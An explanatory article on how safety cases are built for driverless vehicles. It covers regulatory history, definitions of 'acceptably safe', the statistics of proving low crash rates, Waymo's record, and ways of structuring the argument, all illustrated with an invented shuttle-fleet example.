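# Safety cases for AI and autonomous systems: how safety management, operational risk and system safety are combined in one argument

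## What a safety case is and what "safe enough" means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and, in recent years, driverless vehicles. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case for a regulator, an independent assessor or the company's own safety board, any of which can refuse permission.

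Safety cases suit systems that an inspector can't check against a finished list of rules. An inspector can pull on a seat belt and measure the force at which it fails. A driverless vehicle meets situations that nobody wrote down beforehand, and much of its behaviour comes from machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases are attractive for such vehicles because their flexibility lets a developer use a new technique before any standard covers it. The developer then has to supply the reasoning that a rulebook would otherwise contain, and somebody else has to judge it.

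### Origins

In 1984 Britain introduced the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which required operators of the most dangerous chemical sites to explain to the regulator, in a written report, how they controlled their hazards. Engineers came to call such a report a safety case. On 6 July 1988 escaping gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation and that the regulator replace many detailed rules with goals. Safety case regulations followed for offshore installations in 1992, and for railways in 1994, as the government broke up British Rail.

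The defence sector also adopted safety cases. By February 2004, those for the Tornado, a Royal Air Force strike aircraft, used a standard diagram notation, and a UK government annex (2004) explains the symbols.

Safety cases came late to road vehicles. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, appeared in 2020, and Wagner and Carlan date the general use of safety cases for driverless vehicles from then. A UN regulation on automated driving also requires a safety case. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, the UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

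### An example, and the words for danger

In this fictional example, with invented figures, a company runs twenty driverless shuttles in a town. They carry passengers on town routes at up to 40 km/h and together cover about 2.2 million km a year, or roughly 300 km per shuttle per day. Remote assistants in a control room help when a shuttle cannot resolve a situation alone.

Each shuttle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists the parts of that task: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination. Under the same regulation, a remote operator may ask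 the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle stands still, but may not drive the vehicle. The shuttles' remote assistants work within that limit.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic, for which the developer designed the system. For the shuttles, it would specify the streets, the 40 km/h maximum speed, the heaviest rain in which they may run, and whether they run after dark. An ADS that drives well in its ODD may drive badly one street outside it, so a safety claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies the ODD.

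A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A shuttle that heads for an occupied crossing without braking is in a hazardous state, whatever the cause. The cause could be dirt on a camera, and the harm would be an injured pedestrian. The distinction between hazard, cause and harm matters because one hazard can have a dozen causes, and an engineer who lists only causes will miss some. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk left after all safety measures are in place, and it is never zero for a vehicle that moves among people.

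### Claim, argument and evidence

UL 4600, as Wagner and Carlan quote it, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. Such a case has three parts. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "a shuttle gives way to pedestrians on crossings". Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, analyses, inspections and records from the road. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. People writing a safety case most easily leave out the argument, because a thick file of test results can seem sufficient without it.

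A safety case splits its main claim into smaller claims, and splits those again, until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Wagner and Carlan point out that the reasoning is usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. They call an argument valid if its premises would justify enough confidence in the conclusion if they were true, and sound if the premises are also true. For example, an argument from braking tests may be valid but unsound because the tests used last year's software.

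How to split the main claim is a matter of choice. Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, illustrates one common way in the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020). His main claim is that the automated driving system will behave safely in all the conditions of its ODD, with a tolerable level of residual risk. To support it he wants evidence for six further claims:

- the developer understands the ODD well enough to specify safe behaviour in it;
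- the developer has identified the hazards that arise from the system's performance and derived safety requirements from them;
- the target for each hazard fits the overall definition of "acceptably safe";
- resilient design, validation and monitoring on the road have made unknown dangerous situations less probable;
- the design can meet the targets in principle, and the developer knows its limits well enough to shrink the ODD if necessary;
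- tests have confirmed that the system keeps to its safety goals under the conditions already known to cause trouble.

The claim about targets depends on a definition of "safe enough" that has to come from elsewhere. Without one, the developer can do everything else on the list well and still be unable to tell whether the result is good enough.

Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram. The most familiar notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. According to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with methods for breaking software requirements into goals. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register were among the partners in the early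 trials. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) now gives the authoritative definition.

In GSN a goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is a pointer to evidence. Context boxes fix the meaning of terms and the setting. An assumption, as Adelard, a vendor of software for safety cases, explains it, is a supporting proposition that has no support of its own within the argument. A small fragment for the shuttles, from top to bottom, could read:

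- Goal 1: the shuttles are acceptably safe on the town routes.
  - Context: the ODD document, which includes driving after dark.
  - Context: the company's definition of "acceptably safe".
  - Assumption: the company's list of hazards is complete.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard on the list.
    - Goal 2: a shuttle gives way to pedestrians on crossings.
      - Solution: the track-test report on crossings.
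    - Goal 3: a shuttle does not move off while somebody stands in the doorway.
      - Solution: the test report on the door interlock.

A sceptical reader can use the fragment to find gaps in the argument. If every crossing test took place in daylight, the reader can trace the track-test report up to goal 2 and see from the ODD box that goal 2 has to hold at night too. The company must then either test at night or take the shuttles off the streets at dusk. The assumption about hazards also deserves suspicion, because the whole strategy depends on it and nothing in the fragment supports it. A careful author would turn it into a goal and say how the company looked for hazards.

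### Test reports, risk assessments, certificates and management systems

A safety case draws on several other things that people can mistake for it, such as test reports. A test report records the test conditions and results, for example that a shuttle stopped at a dummy pedestrian in all 400 runs. The safety case also needs an argument about whether the dummy resembled a child behind a parked van and whether 400 runs are enough.

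In a risk assessment, a company lists hazards, estimates their likelihood and severity, and chooses measures to reduce them. A safety case uses these results and adds reasons for believing the estimates, for thinking the list of hazards is complete, and for accepting the remaining risk. A company can fill in a risk table without giving these reasons, which leaves an outsider little to examine except the numbers.

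An authority issues a certificate if the applicant's safety argument satisfies it. Under the EU's approval rules, the manufacturer states in its application that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and the approval authority issues the certificate. A company is mistaken if it cites its certificate as the reason its vehicle is safe, because the certificate can be no better than the material the authority relied on.

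A safety management system (SMS) consists of an organisation's formal policies, roles and processes for finding, reducing and checking risk. One SMS may cover many products, whereas a safety case concerns a particular system in a particular use. The shuttle company could have an excellent SMS but operate a shuttle that cannot recognise wheelchairs. The SMS still matters to the safety case because readers will trust a test report more if they trust the organisation that produced it. For this reason, Wagner and Carlan devote one of the three main branches of their framework to the organisation.

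### Four meanings of "acceptably safe"

Automotive engineers are most familiar with the phrase **absence of unreasonable risk**. Wagner and Carlan describe how, under ISO 21448, a standard on driving functions that perform poorly without being broken, the developer defines this by setting a risk acceptance criterion. The criterion may be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a qualitative condition. This approach works for any hazard, including those no human driver causes, and lets a developer divide an overall limit into targets for brakes, cameras and software. Its weakness is the word "unreasonable", whose meaning, Wagner and Carlan note, depends on the organisation's appetite for risk, so a bold company and a cautious one can make the same claim about very different vehicles.

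The European Commission partly closed this gap in the 2022 text of its regulation, which defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD. This makes human driving the standard instead of letting the company choose one. The definition doesn't specify how good the human driver is, and because it uses overall risk, lower risk for passengers can offset higher risk for cyclists.

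**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British workplace safety law and does not require a comparison with human drivers. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to reduce it, and may stop reducing it only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 bases its general duties on the same idea. British regulators also treat some risks as unacceptable, however great the sacrifice needed to reduce them.

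ALARP can require improvements even to systems that already do well. A shuttle ten times safer than any bus driver would still fail the test if a cheap sensor could make it safer. But the test sets no fixed level of safety. The party that pays for a safety measure usually estimates its cost, and two operators can reach different answers about the same vehicle. Neither answer shows whether the street has become safer or more dangerous for pedestrians since the shuttles arrived.

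**Better than the average human driver** is the easiest standard to justify to the public, because replacing average drivers with better ones on the same roads means fewer people get hurt. Outsiders can also count the outcomes. The UK government's consultation cites research by Waymo, the American driverless-taxi operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data from Waymo, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The consultation treats this as evidence that current deployments are safer than the average driver, but notes that it covers only one operator and no driving in Britain.

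However, the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is a modest achievement for a machine that never drives drunk. At 2.2 million km a year, the twenty shuttles would also need about 41 years to match the 56.7 million miles behind Waymo's figures, but the company needs to know whether they are safe enough before they carry their first passenger.

**At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver** sets a higher bar because it leaves out impaired and inattentive drivers. Regulators have come to favour it. UN News (2026) reports that under the UN rules a manufacturer must show both that its system poses no unreasonable risk and that it matches or exceeds a competent human driver, so the UN combines two of the four meanings. The comparison seems fair because it holds a machine to the standard the law sets for a person, and an examiner can apply much of it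 before deployment by watching how the vehicle drives. However, there is no agreed description of a competent and careful driver.

Britain has found it hard to define "safe enough" for automated vehicles. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed, so in January 2022 the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers,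 and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The draft principles of 17 June 2026 set the minimum at "equivalent". Some respondents called this standard unambitious, and a survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher one could significantly increase public support. The UK government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard would add demands beyond the UN rules and so delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay depends on the assumption that the vehicles would bring those benefits.

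Ministers also declined to set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British deployments are too small to yield statistically significant results soon, crash rates differ between types of road, and police data have gaps in some areas. Collision counts also come after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about conduct, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and staying within design limits. The government reasons that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers. This may not follow, because a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a way no person would. The government acknowledges in the consultation that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

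Other regulators have chosen other stand-ins for the ideal driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment that would use as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The draft UN guidance may accommodate all of these stand-ins. Under a proposed amendment to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN body that drafts vehicle rules, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. The manufacturer could compare its system with data on a reference driver, check the system's behaviour against what such a driver does, or do both. Britain proposed similar wording on 31 May 2026 in its own amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance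 and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is due for possible adoption in March 2027. Letting manufacturers choose their method is sensible while the methods are new, but two manufacturers could then make the same claim based on quite different comparisons.

### One fleet, several verdicts

The same vehicle can be safe enough under some of the four meanings and not under others. Suppose the shuttles have 0.7 injury crashes per million km, compared with 1.0 for average drivers on the town's streets, 0.8 for human-driven minibuses on the same routes, and 0.5 for careful and competent drivers. Suppose also that driving more slowly on one busy street would add a minute to passengers' trips and prevent one injury crash every five years, which would bring the shuttles' rate down to about 0.6.

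| Meaning of "acceptably safe" | Yardstick | Shuttles at 0.7 | Shuttles at 0.6, after the speed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| No unreasonable risk, on the European Commission's definition | 0.8 | Pass | Pass |
| Competent and careful driver | 0.5 | Fail | Fail |
| ALARP | No worthwhile measure left undone | Fail | Pass, if nothing else is practicable |

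Conversely, a shuttle with 0.3 injury crashes per million km would pass every comparison with human drivers and still fail ALARP if its operator had ignored a cheap improvement. The totals can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. Shuttles that nearly eliminated passenger injuries but hit cyclists more often than human drivers do could still be safer overall than the average driver, but they would violate the British draft principle that no group of road users should bear a disproportionate increase in risk.

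The figures in the table are also much more precise than any the company would have. At 0.7, the fleet would have about 1.5 injury crashes a year on average, compared with about 1.1 for careful and competent drivers covering the same distance. Chance could hide that difference for years, so the company has to argue largely from tests, analysis and the quality of its own work.

The company also has to state its choice in the context box beside goal 1. Here it takes the competent and careful driver as the minimum, in line with the UN and British rules, and commits to any cheap further measure. With a rate of 0.6, that choice would keep the shuttles off the streets until the company improved them or narrowed their ODD.

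## Joining several kinds of argument under one claim

The shuttle company cannot prove its main claim by driving and counting deaths, because fatal crashes are too rare. If they happen at random at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below an unacceptable rate r, the company must drive far enough without a fatal crash that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = (ln 20)/r, or about 3/r.

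To rule out a rate of 1 death per 100 million km, the fleet has to cover about 300 million km without a fatal crash. At the shuttles' 2.19 million km a year, that would take 137 years. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the distance to about 474 million km and the time to about 217 years. The target is also lenient, because the American rate is lower. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.7 to 0.9 per 100 million km.

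In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers in the United States. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count falls only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

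Testing for more common kinds of harm takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could rule that rate out by driving just under 4 million miles without an injury. The shuttles would have to carry passengers for about three years to drive that far.

The formula also treats every kilometre as equally relevant, as if software, roads and traffic never changed. A researcher who took part in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, still thinks the calculation is useful because it exposes overoptimistic claims even under the best conditions. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. This is closer to how companies work, since they know more about a vehicle than its mileage when they put it on the road. But the developer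 must then justify that earlier confidence with design analysis, tests and the quality of the organisation.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) by the end of June 2026, about the distance RAND calculated. They drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

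| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article based on Waymo's crash reports, helps to explain this difference. In 48 of the 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind.

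The operator made these comparisons itself, although anyone can rebuild them from public crash reports and its published mileage. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 68% fewer such crashes than with human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%, while Waymo's page reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and periods, so both may be right, but a developer who uses one in a safety case should explain the choice.

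Waymo's use of newer cars doesn't explain much of the difference in claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the insurance study of 25.3 million miles still found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the latest generation of human-driven vehicles.

No comparable figures exist for other operators. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, but this does not measure how often crashes happen.

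Waymo includes fatal crashes in its most serious category but does not compare them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the US rate, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two would mean little. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

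Waymo offers indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software into the simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal deaths that only a machine would cause, because the sample included no such crashes.

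The comparison also uses the average driver, but the shuttle company has committed to the standard of a competent and careful one. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot turn the model into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The 271 million miles also combine driving by many software releases. Analysts also point out that Waymo drove on urban roads it had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

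So the shuttle company can cite Waymo's crash record as proof that a driverless vehicle can injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not as proof about its own shuttles, which have different sensors and software and run in a different town. Waymo itself relies on its safety case, not the record, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that judgement.

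### Five ways to divide the claim

If no single kind of evidence is enough, the argument has to combine several, and its author must decide how to divide the main claim among them. That division determines which problems a reader will notice.

The shuttles' diagram splits the claim by hazard. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by a British vehicle-engineering firm for the UK Department for Transport, gives a short list of hazards for low-speed automated vehicles. A vehicle may collide with something, or harm its passengers through hard braking, a moving door, an electric shock or a fire. Passengers may also fall ill or be assaulted on board. Splitting the claim this way lets an inspector start from an injury and find every measure that should have prevented it, but it makes shared causes harder to see. If one power supply feeds the camera, the door lock and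 the radio link, its failure appears as three minor problems in three branches, and no single branch shows that they happen at once. A badly run workshop is a worse problem, because it contributes to nearly every hazard but has no branch of its own.

Waymo divides its work into three layers, architecture, behaviour and operation, and evaluates every new release against acceptance criteria for each layer. Architecture covers the vehicle's hardware, its computers and their faults. Behaviour is how the vehicle drives among other road users, and operation is everything around the trip, such as routing and remote assistance. The layers match the way specialists work, so each team can be responsible for its part.

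A safety case divided by layer can miss hazards that fall between teams. Understanding AI describes a crash in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove round it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Stopping is often right on a quiet city street, and a wrong turn is usually harmless, but the combination was dangerous here. A case divided by layer therefore needs an explicit claim that the operation never sends a vehicle to a place where it has no safe way to stop.

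Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published a framework in 2021 that divides the claim by principle. It has five claims:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and corrects the safety problems that it finds.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in events that nobody can avoid.
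- **Trustworthy:** the enterprise deserves trust.

A member of the public can follow the five claims, and they put the company's conduct on the same level as the vehicle's engineering. Their weakness is that they overlap. If a software error appears only in heavy rain, it could count against proficiency, fail-safety or improvement, and the owner of each claim may expect another owner to deal with it. The claims also give a resident no information about the junction outside her house.

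### Dividing by stage of life

A fourth approach follows the system from first idea to service. The best-developed example is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York. They set out eight stages of work, each of which ends with a piece of the argument:

1. define the operating context and show that the definition is adequate;
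2. identify the hazardous scenarios;
3. write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios under control;
4. derive safety requirements from the concept;
5. justify the design;
6. find and manage the failures that the design itself could introduce;
7. deal with operation outside the defined context;
8. verify the result.

The stages feed a GSN argument whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues split this into two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe when it leaves that context, whether through a planned handover to a human or by accident. For the shuttles, the second claim would cover a cloudburst heavier than the ODD allows. Many developers argue only the first claim, although a vehicle is least likely to have been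 tested much at the ODD boundary.

The developer repeats this pattern at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down through each subsystem, arguing that it has met the requirements at that level and managed any new failures. A reader can therefore trace a requirement such as "stop for a person on a crossing" to the requirements it creates for the cameras, the planning software and the brakes.

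Hawkins and colleagues also mark some places in the diagram with a black square, called an assurance claim point, where the safety case's author must add a separate argument for trusting the marked item. One of these points is beside the list of hazardous scenarios, so an author who follows the pattern has to argue that the list is complete, which the shuttles' fragment assumed.

The guidance deliberately covers only work before deployment, not the running of the service, so a company could complete all eight stages and still have no argument about its control room. It also excludes collaborating systems and legal and ethical questions. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists.

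Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, extend the stages past deployment. They examine three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment) under six headings from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. They intend the resulting claims to be complete and mutually exclusive. The grid can help reveal gaps, since an author with nothing to write under "measurement" has probably missed something. But the headings can overlap, as when a remote assistant misreads a cluttered screen at night, which involves man, machine and environment. A full grid also does not show that its entries are the right ones.

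The timing of the argument matters as much as its shape. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that car makers widely treat the argument as something to finish after the other work is complete. An author who collects evidence first tends to fit the argument to it. Loba and colleagues prefer the stages that Tim Kelly, an early developer of GSN, described: a preliminary argument after the review of the requirements, an interim one after the initial design and early validation, and an operational one before service. At each stage, the vehicle can still be changed. If the shuttles' preliminary argument had contained a claim about crossings at night, the company could have chosen a better night camera while the design was still on paper.

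### Two organisations, two cases

Under HORIBA MIRA's proposal, the manufacturer submits a report on its system safety case, which covers the vehicle, and the operator submits one on its deployment safety case, which covers the service in a particular place. Each must also provide evidence of an effective safety management system. One company may be both manufacturer and operator.

The division rests on a distinction between the ODD and what HORIBA MIRA calls the target operating domain, the actual routes or area. The manufacturer's ODD may be "urban streets with signal-controlled crossings", while the target operating domain lists the particular streets. HORIBA MIRA wants much of the full-system testing done on the actual route, and would not let a company test in Greenwich and Coventry and then win approval for a route in Milton Keynes where its vehicle has never run. That is expensive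 for a manufacturer with customers in fifty towns, but HORIBA MIRA argues that road layouts vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals in the foreseeable future.

Separate cases put each claim with the organisation that can act on it. For example, a manufacturer can redesign a brake but can't know that a school on the route finishes at 15:15. Separate cases also create a boundary that each side can misjudge. MISRA, a collaboration of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and consultancies, examines this problem for road transport as a whole in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). It divides the claim that a transport service will not harm people into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. It warns that the top claim may fail even if all three hold, because one party may have made a false assumption about another's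 work, or because the parts together may behave in a way that none does alone. No organisation has the job of checking those assumptions, and MISRA doubts that this will change. It recommends that each organisation at least write down the significant ones and work openly.

### The railway precedent

Railways have dealt with a similar boundary for decades. EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling, the equipment that keeps trains apart. Its safety case puts three reports side by side:

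- The **quality management report** shows that the supplier controlled its work throughout the system's life, for example its documents, its tests and the competence of its staff. The aim is to reduce human error in development.
- The **safety management report** shows how the supplier identified hazards, set safety requirements, reviewed the design and kept the people who checked the work sufficiently independent of those who did it.
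- The **technical safety report** explains why the design is safe. It covers correct operation, the effects of faults, external influences such as heat and electrical interference, and the results of tests.

A definition of the system comes before the three reports, and a list of related safety cases and a conclusion come after them. All three reports are mandatory, so a supplier can't make up for careless project management with good circuit design.

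The standard also distinguishes a case for a generic product, such as a signalling computer, from a case for a generic type of application and a case for one specific installation. A railway can reuse the computer's case on many lines because the technical safety report has to list safety-related application conditions, the rules that users of the product must follow for the case to hold. For example, the computer may need a yearly inspection or a cabinet kept below a certain temperature. Whoever writes the case for the installation has to show how the railway meets each condition, or pass the condition on to somebody who can.

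The application condition also works well for a driverless shuttle, although a shuttle is harder to make a safety case for than a signalling computer, which works inside a fenced railway with trained staff. When one organisation's safety case relies on an assumption, the condition makes it a task in another organisation's safety case.

### Three arguments that authors often mix

EN 50129's three reports support the top claim in different ways, and the difference matters in any safety case. The shuttle's door interlock, which prevents the shuttle from moving off while somebody stands in the doorway, is an example.

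The argument that **the product is safe** is about the shuttle. When the interlock detects a person in the doorway, it cuts power to the motor, so the shuttle does not move.

The argument that **the evidence can be trusted** is about the company's knowledge of the shuttle. The company argues that the sensors on the test rig were accurate, that the tests used the software now on the streets, and that someone other than the designer ran the tests.

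The argument that **the rules were followed** is about the developer's conduct. The developer carried out the steps of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and has the documents to show it.

Any of the three can hold while another fails. A developer may follow every step of the standard and still build an interlock that fails to detect a toddler. An excellent test may show conclusively that the interlock does not work. A hobbyist's device may be safe, although nobody would have grounds to believe it.

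Safety case authors run into trouble when they use one kind of argument where another is needed. If "developed to ISO 26262" sits directly beneath "the shuttle does not move off while somebody stands in the doorway", the reader never learns how the interlock prevents the accident. Loba and colleagues make the same objection to a file built only from the documents that the standards require, which they consider insufficient for automated driving. Compliance is still a reason to trust a developer's evidence, because a developer that followed a demanding process has probably made fewer mistakes. The author should therefore attach it to the trust argument and say how much it adds. The law may also require compliance whether or not it makes anyone safer, and the company needs a separate record of that.

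### The skeleton for the shuttle service

If the shuttle company bought its vehicles from a separate manufacturer, the safety case for the service could have seven parts: functional safety, operational risk, human factors, emergency management, safety management and culture, change management, and technical compliance. Functional safety is paired with a claim about performance limits, because a shuttle with no faults can still fail to recognise a wheelchair.

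- **Goal 1: the shuttle service is acceptably safe on the town routes for as long as it runs.**
  - Context: the ODD, the list of streets, and the company's definition of "acceptably safe", with the competent and careful driver as the minimum.
  - Strategy: argue over the vehicle, the service, and the upkeep of both.
    - **Goal 2: the shuttle drives safely within its ODD and copes when it reaches the edge.** The manufacturer owns this goal.
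      - 2.1 *Functional safety:* faults in the brakes, sensors, computers or software create no unreasonable risk.
      - 2.2 *Performance limits:* a shuttle without faults perceives and reacts well enough, and withstands foreseeable misuse.
      - 2.3 A shuttle that cannot safely go on reaches a mitigated risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop, in a place where stopping is safe.
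    - **Goal 3: the service on these streets is safe.** The operator owns this goal.
      - 3.1 *Operational risk:* the routes fit the ODD, and the operator controls the hazards of each street and stop.
      - 3.2 *Human factors:* remote assistants, maintenance staff, passengers and other road users can do what the argument expects of them.
      - 3.3 *Emergency management:* after a crash, fire or breakdown, staff and emergency services can limit the harm.
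    - **Goal 4: goals 2 and 3 stay true.** Both organisations own this goal.
      - 4.1 *Safety management and culture:* people report problems, and managers act on them.
      - 4.2 *Change management:* nobody changes the software, the routes or the staffing before checking every claim that the change affects.
- **Beside the tree, *technical compliance*:** a record of each applicable law and standard and the evidence that the service meets it. Where compliance gives a reason to trust a piece of evidence, a link leads from the record to that evidence.

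Each piece of evidence in the tree also comes with a short argument for why the reader should trust it, as with York's assurance claim points.

The skeleton combines different ways of dividing the argument. Its upper level is divided by organisation, so every claim has an owner. Under goal 3 the argument would go hazard by hazard, and goal 4 covers the years after launch, which SACE leaves out. Claim 2.3 deals with the kind of stop that went wrong on US 101, but the manufacturer can't support it alone, because only the operator knows which streets have a place to pull over.

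The skeleton needs a list of such dependencies beside it, with an owner for each. Some of them, with invented figures:

| Claim | What it takes for granted | Who must make it true |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Functional safety | The workshop replaces brake parts at the intervals that the manufacturer set | Operator |
| 2.2 Performance limits | No shuttle runs in heavier rain than the ODD allows | Operator's control room |
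| 3.1 Operational risk | The manufacturer's tests included junctions like those on the routes | Manufacturer |
| 3.2 Human factors | A shuttle asks for help about once every 50 km | Manufacturer |
| 3.3 Emergency management | A remote assistant notices a stranded shuttle within a minute | Operator's control room |
| 4.1 Safety management | The manufacturer passes on faults that it finds in other towns' fleets | Manufacturer |
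| 4.2 Change management | The town gives warning of new cycle lanes and roadworks | Town council |
| Technical compliance | The certificate covers the software version now in use | Both |

A change that looks like an improvement can break the case, as the request rate in the table shows. At one request per 50 km, the fleet's 6,000 km a day produce 120 requests, or 8 an hour over a 15-hour service day. If each takes three minutes, the control room has 24 minutes of work an hour, which two assistants can handle with time to watch the screens. Suppose the manufacturer then releases more cautious software that asks for help every 10 km. The evidence for goal 2 gets stronger, because the shuttles no longer attempt difficult manoeuvres. But the control room now receives 40 requests an hour, which keeps both assistants busy without a break. Nobody is free to notice the stranded shuttle within a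 minute, so claim 3.3 fails along with claim 3.2, although neither organisation made an error in its own part. To catch this, the operator would have to treat the request rate as an application condition on the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to tell the operator about any release that changes the rate before deploying it.

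## Functional safety, performance limits and machine learning

In the shuttles' skeleton, engineers use ISO 26262 to support claim 2.1, which covers parts that break, and ISO 21448 to support claim 2.2, which covers a shuttle that drives badly even though nothing is broken. Machine learning makes both claims harder to support.

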